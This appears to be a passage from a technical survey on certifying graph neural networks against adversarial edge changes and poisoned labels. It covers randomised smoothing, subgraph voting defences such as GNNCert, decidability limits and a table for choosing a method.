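The guarantee is probabilistic because the user can only estimate $P$ by sampling. If the model returns $c$ on all 10,000 random copies, the user can be 99.9% confident that $P$ is at least 0.9993. At $p=0.6$, this certifies the prediction against up to 12 deletions, the most that 10,000 copies can certify at this confidence. On a citation network of 2,708 papers, the same 10,000 runs can be used for every node. But at 99.9% confidence per node, up to about three wrong certificates would be unsurprising.

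Edge additions are harder to certify. After $r$ additions, the same argument guarantees only $p^rP$. At $p=0.6$, that can certify one addition but never two. Certifying more requires a higher $p$ or random copies with added edges, but in a sparse graph the added edges soon outnumber the real ones. Cora has 5,429 edges, and adding each missing edge with a probability of 1% would give a copy about 73,000 more. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann addressed this in 2020 by using separate probabilities for additions and deletions. In 2024, Lai and colleagues extended smoothing to injected nodes with node-aware bi-smoothing.

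### Dividing the graph and voting

A voting defence such as GNNCert (2024) also certifies a modified classifier, but without random sampling. GNNCert uses a fixed hash function to assign each pair of nodes to a group, which divides the edges among $T$ subgraphs. The network classifies each subgraph separately, and GNNCert predicts the class with the most votes.

Adding or deleting one edge alters only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If 22 of 30 subgraphs vote for class A and 6 for class B, the prediction withstands any seven edge changes, because A would still lead by 15 to 13 in the worst case. Liu and colleagues list such defences among those with probabilistic guarantees, but the guarantee is deterministic once the hash function is fixed.

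Certifying against additions takes no more computation than certifying against deletions here, and 30 runs of the network replace a search over millions of graphs. But each subgraph contains only a small part of the structure. Dividing a molecule's 20 bonds among 30 subgraphs leaves less than one bond in each on average, so the network receives little more than a list of atoms. The user also needs to train the network on such subgraphs, or its votes will be poor. Voting therefore suits graphs with many redundant edges much better than MUTAG.

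Edges can be grouped by what the attacker controls. In a directed graph, the hash function can put all the edges that leave one account into the same subgraph. An attacker with three accounts then changes at most three votes on anyone else's prediction, however many edges those accounts create. This certificate does not cover the attacker's own accounts, because edges into them can fall in any subgraph, so this version is unsuitable for catching fraudsters who disguise themselves.

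### All graphs, and poisoned labels

Every method so far certifies a prediction for one input graph and a limited set of changes to it. A user might prefer a guarantee for all graphs, for instance that a network never labels a molecule with a certain group of atoms as safe. Sälzer and Lange proved in 2023 that no algorithm can answer all such questions for graph classifiers when the graphs can be arbitrarily large and the node features are rich enough. They also showed that verification is possible for node classifiers if the number of neighbours per node has a fixed limit. Their impossibility result doesn't affect the certificates in SCIP-MPNN or GNNev, because a given graph has only finitely many possible edge changes.

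Poisoned training labels are another threat that RobLight and the other methods for fixed networks don't address. To cover it, the mixed-integer program of Sabanayagam and colleagues has to represent training itself. They use an approximation in which training a very wide network amounts to solving a simpler optimisation problem. They then write the conditions for an optimal solution as constraints, with 0/1 variables for the labels that the attacker flips. For a network of ordinary width, the result is only approximate.

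### Which method to use

| Network and graph | What the attacker changes | Guarantee needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, up to about four layers, small graph or neighbourhood | edges | exact | RobLight |
| Same | edges and continuous features, or edges with extra linear constraints | exact | mixed-integer program, such as GNNev's |
| Same, sum aggregation, very small problem | edges | exact, with a proof that others can check | linear mixed-integer program in exact SCIP |
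| PageRank-based, large graph | edges, local budgets only | exact | Bojchevski and Günnemann's algorithm |
| Graph convolutional, few layers | edge deletions within a budget | certain if positive, may be inconclusive | Zügner and Günnemann's bilinear program |
| Graph convolutional, few layers | a few uncertain edges, with or without features | certain if positive, may be inconclusive | polynomial zonotopes |
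| Any ReLU network on a fixed graph | features | exact | verifier for ordinary networks, such as Marabou |
| Any network, large graph | edges, mostly deletions | high probability, for a smoothed classifier | randomised smoothing |
| Any network, graph with many redundant edges | edge additions and deletions | certain, for a voting classifier | division and voting |
| Very wide network | training labels | exact for the idealised network | mixed-integer program over the labels |
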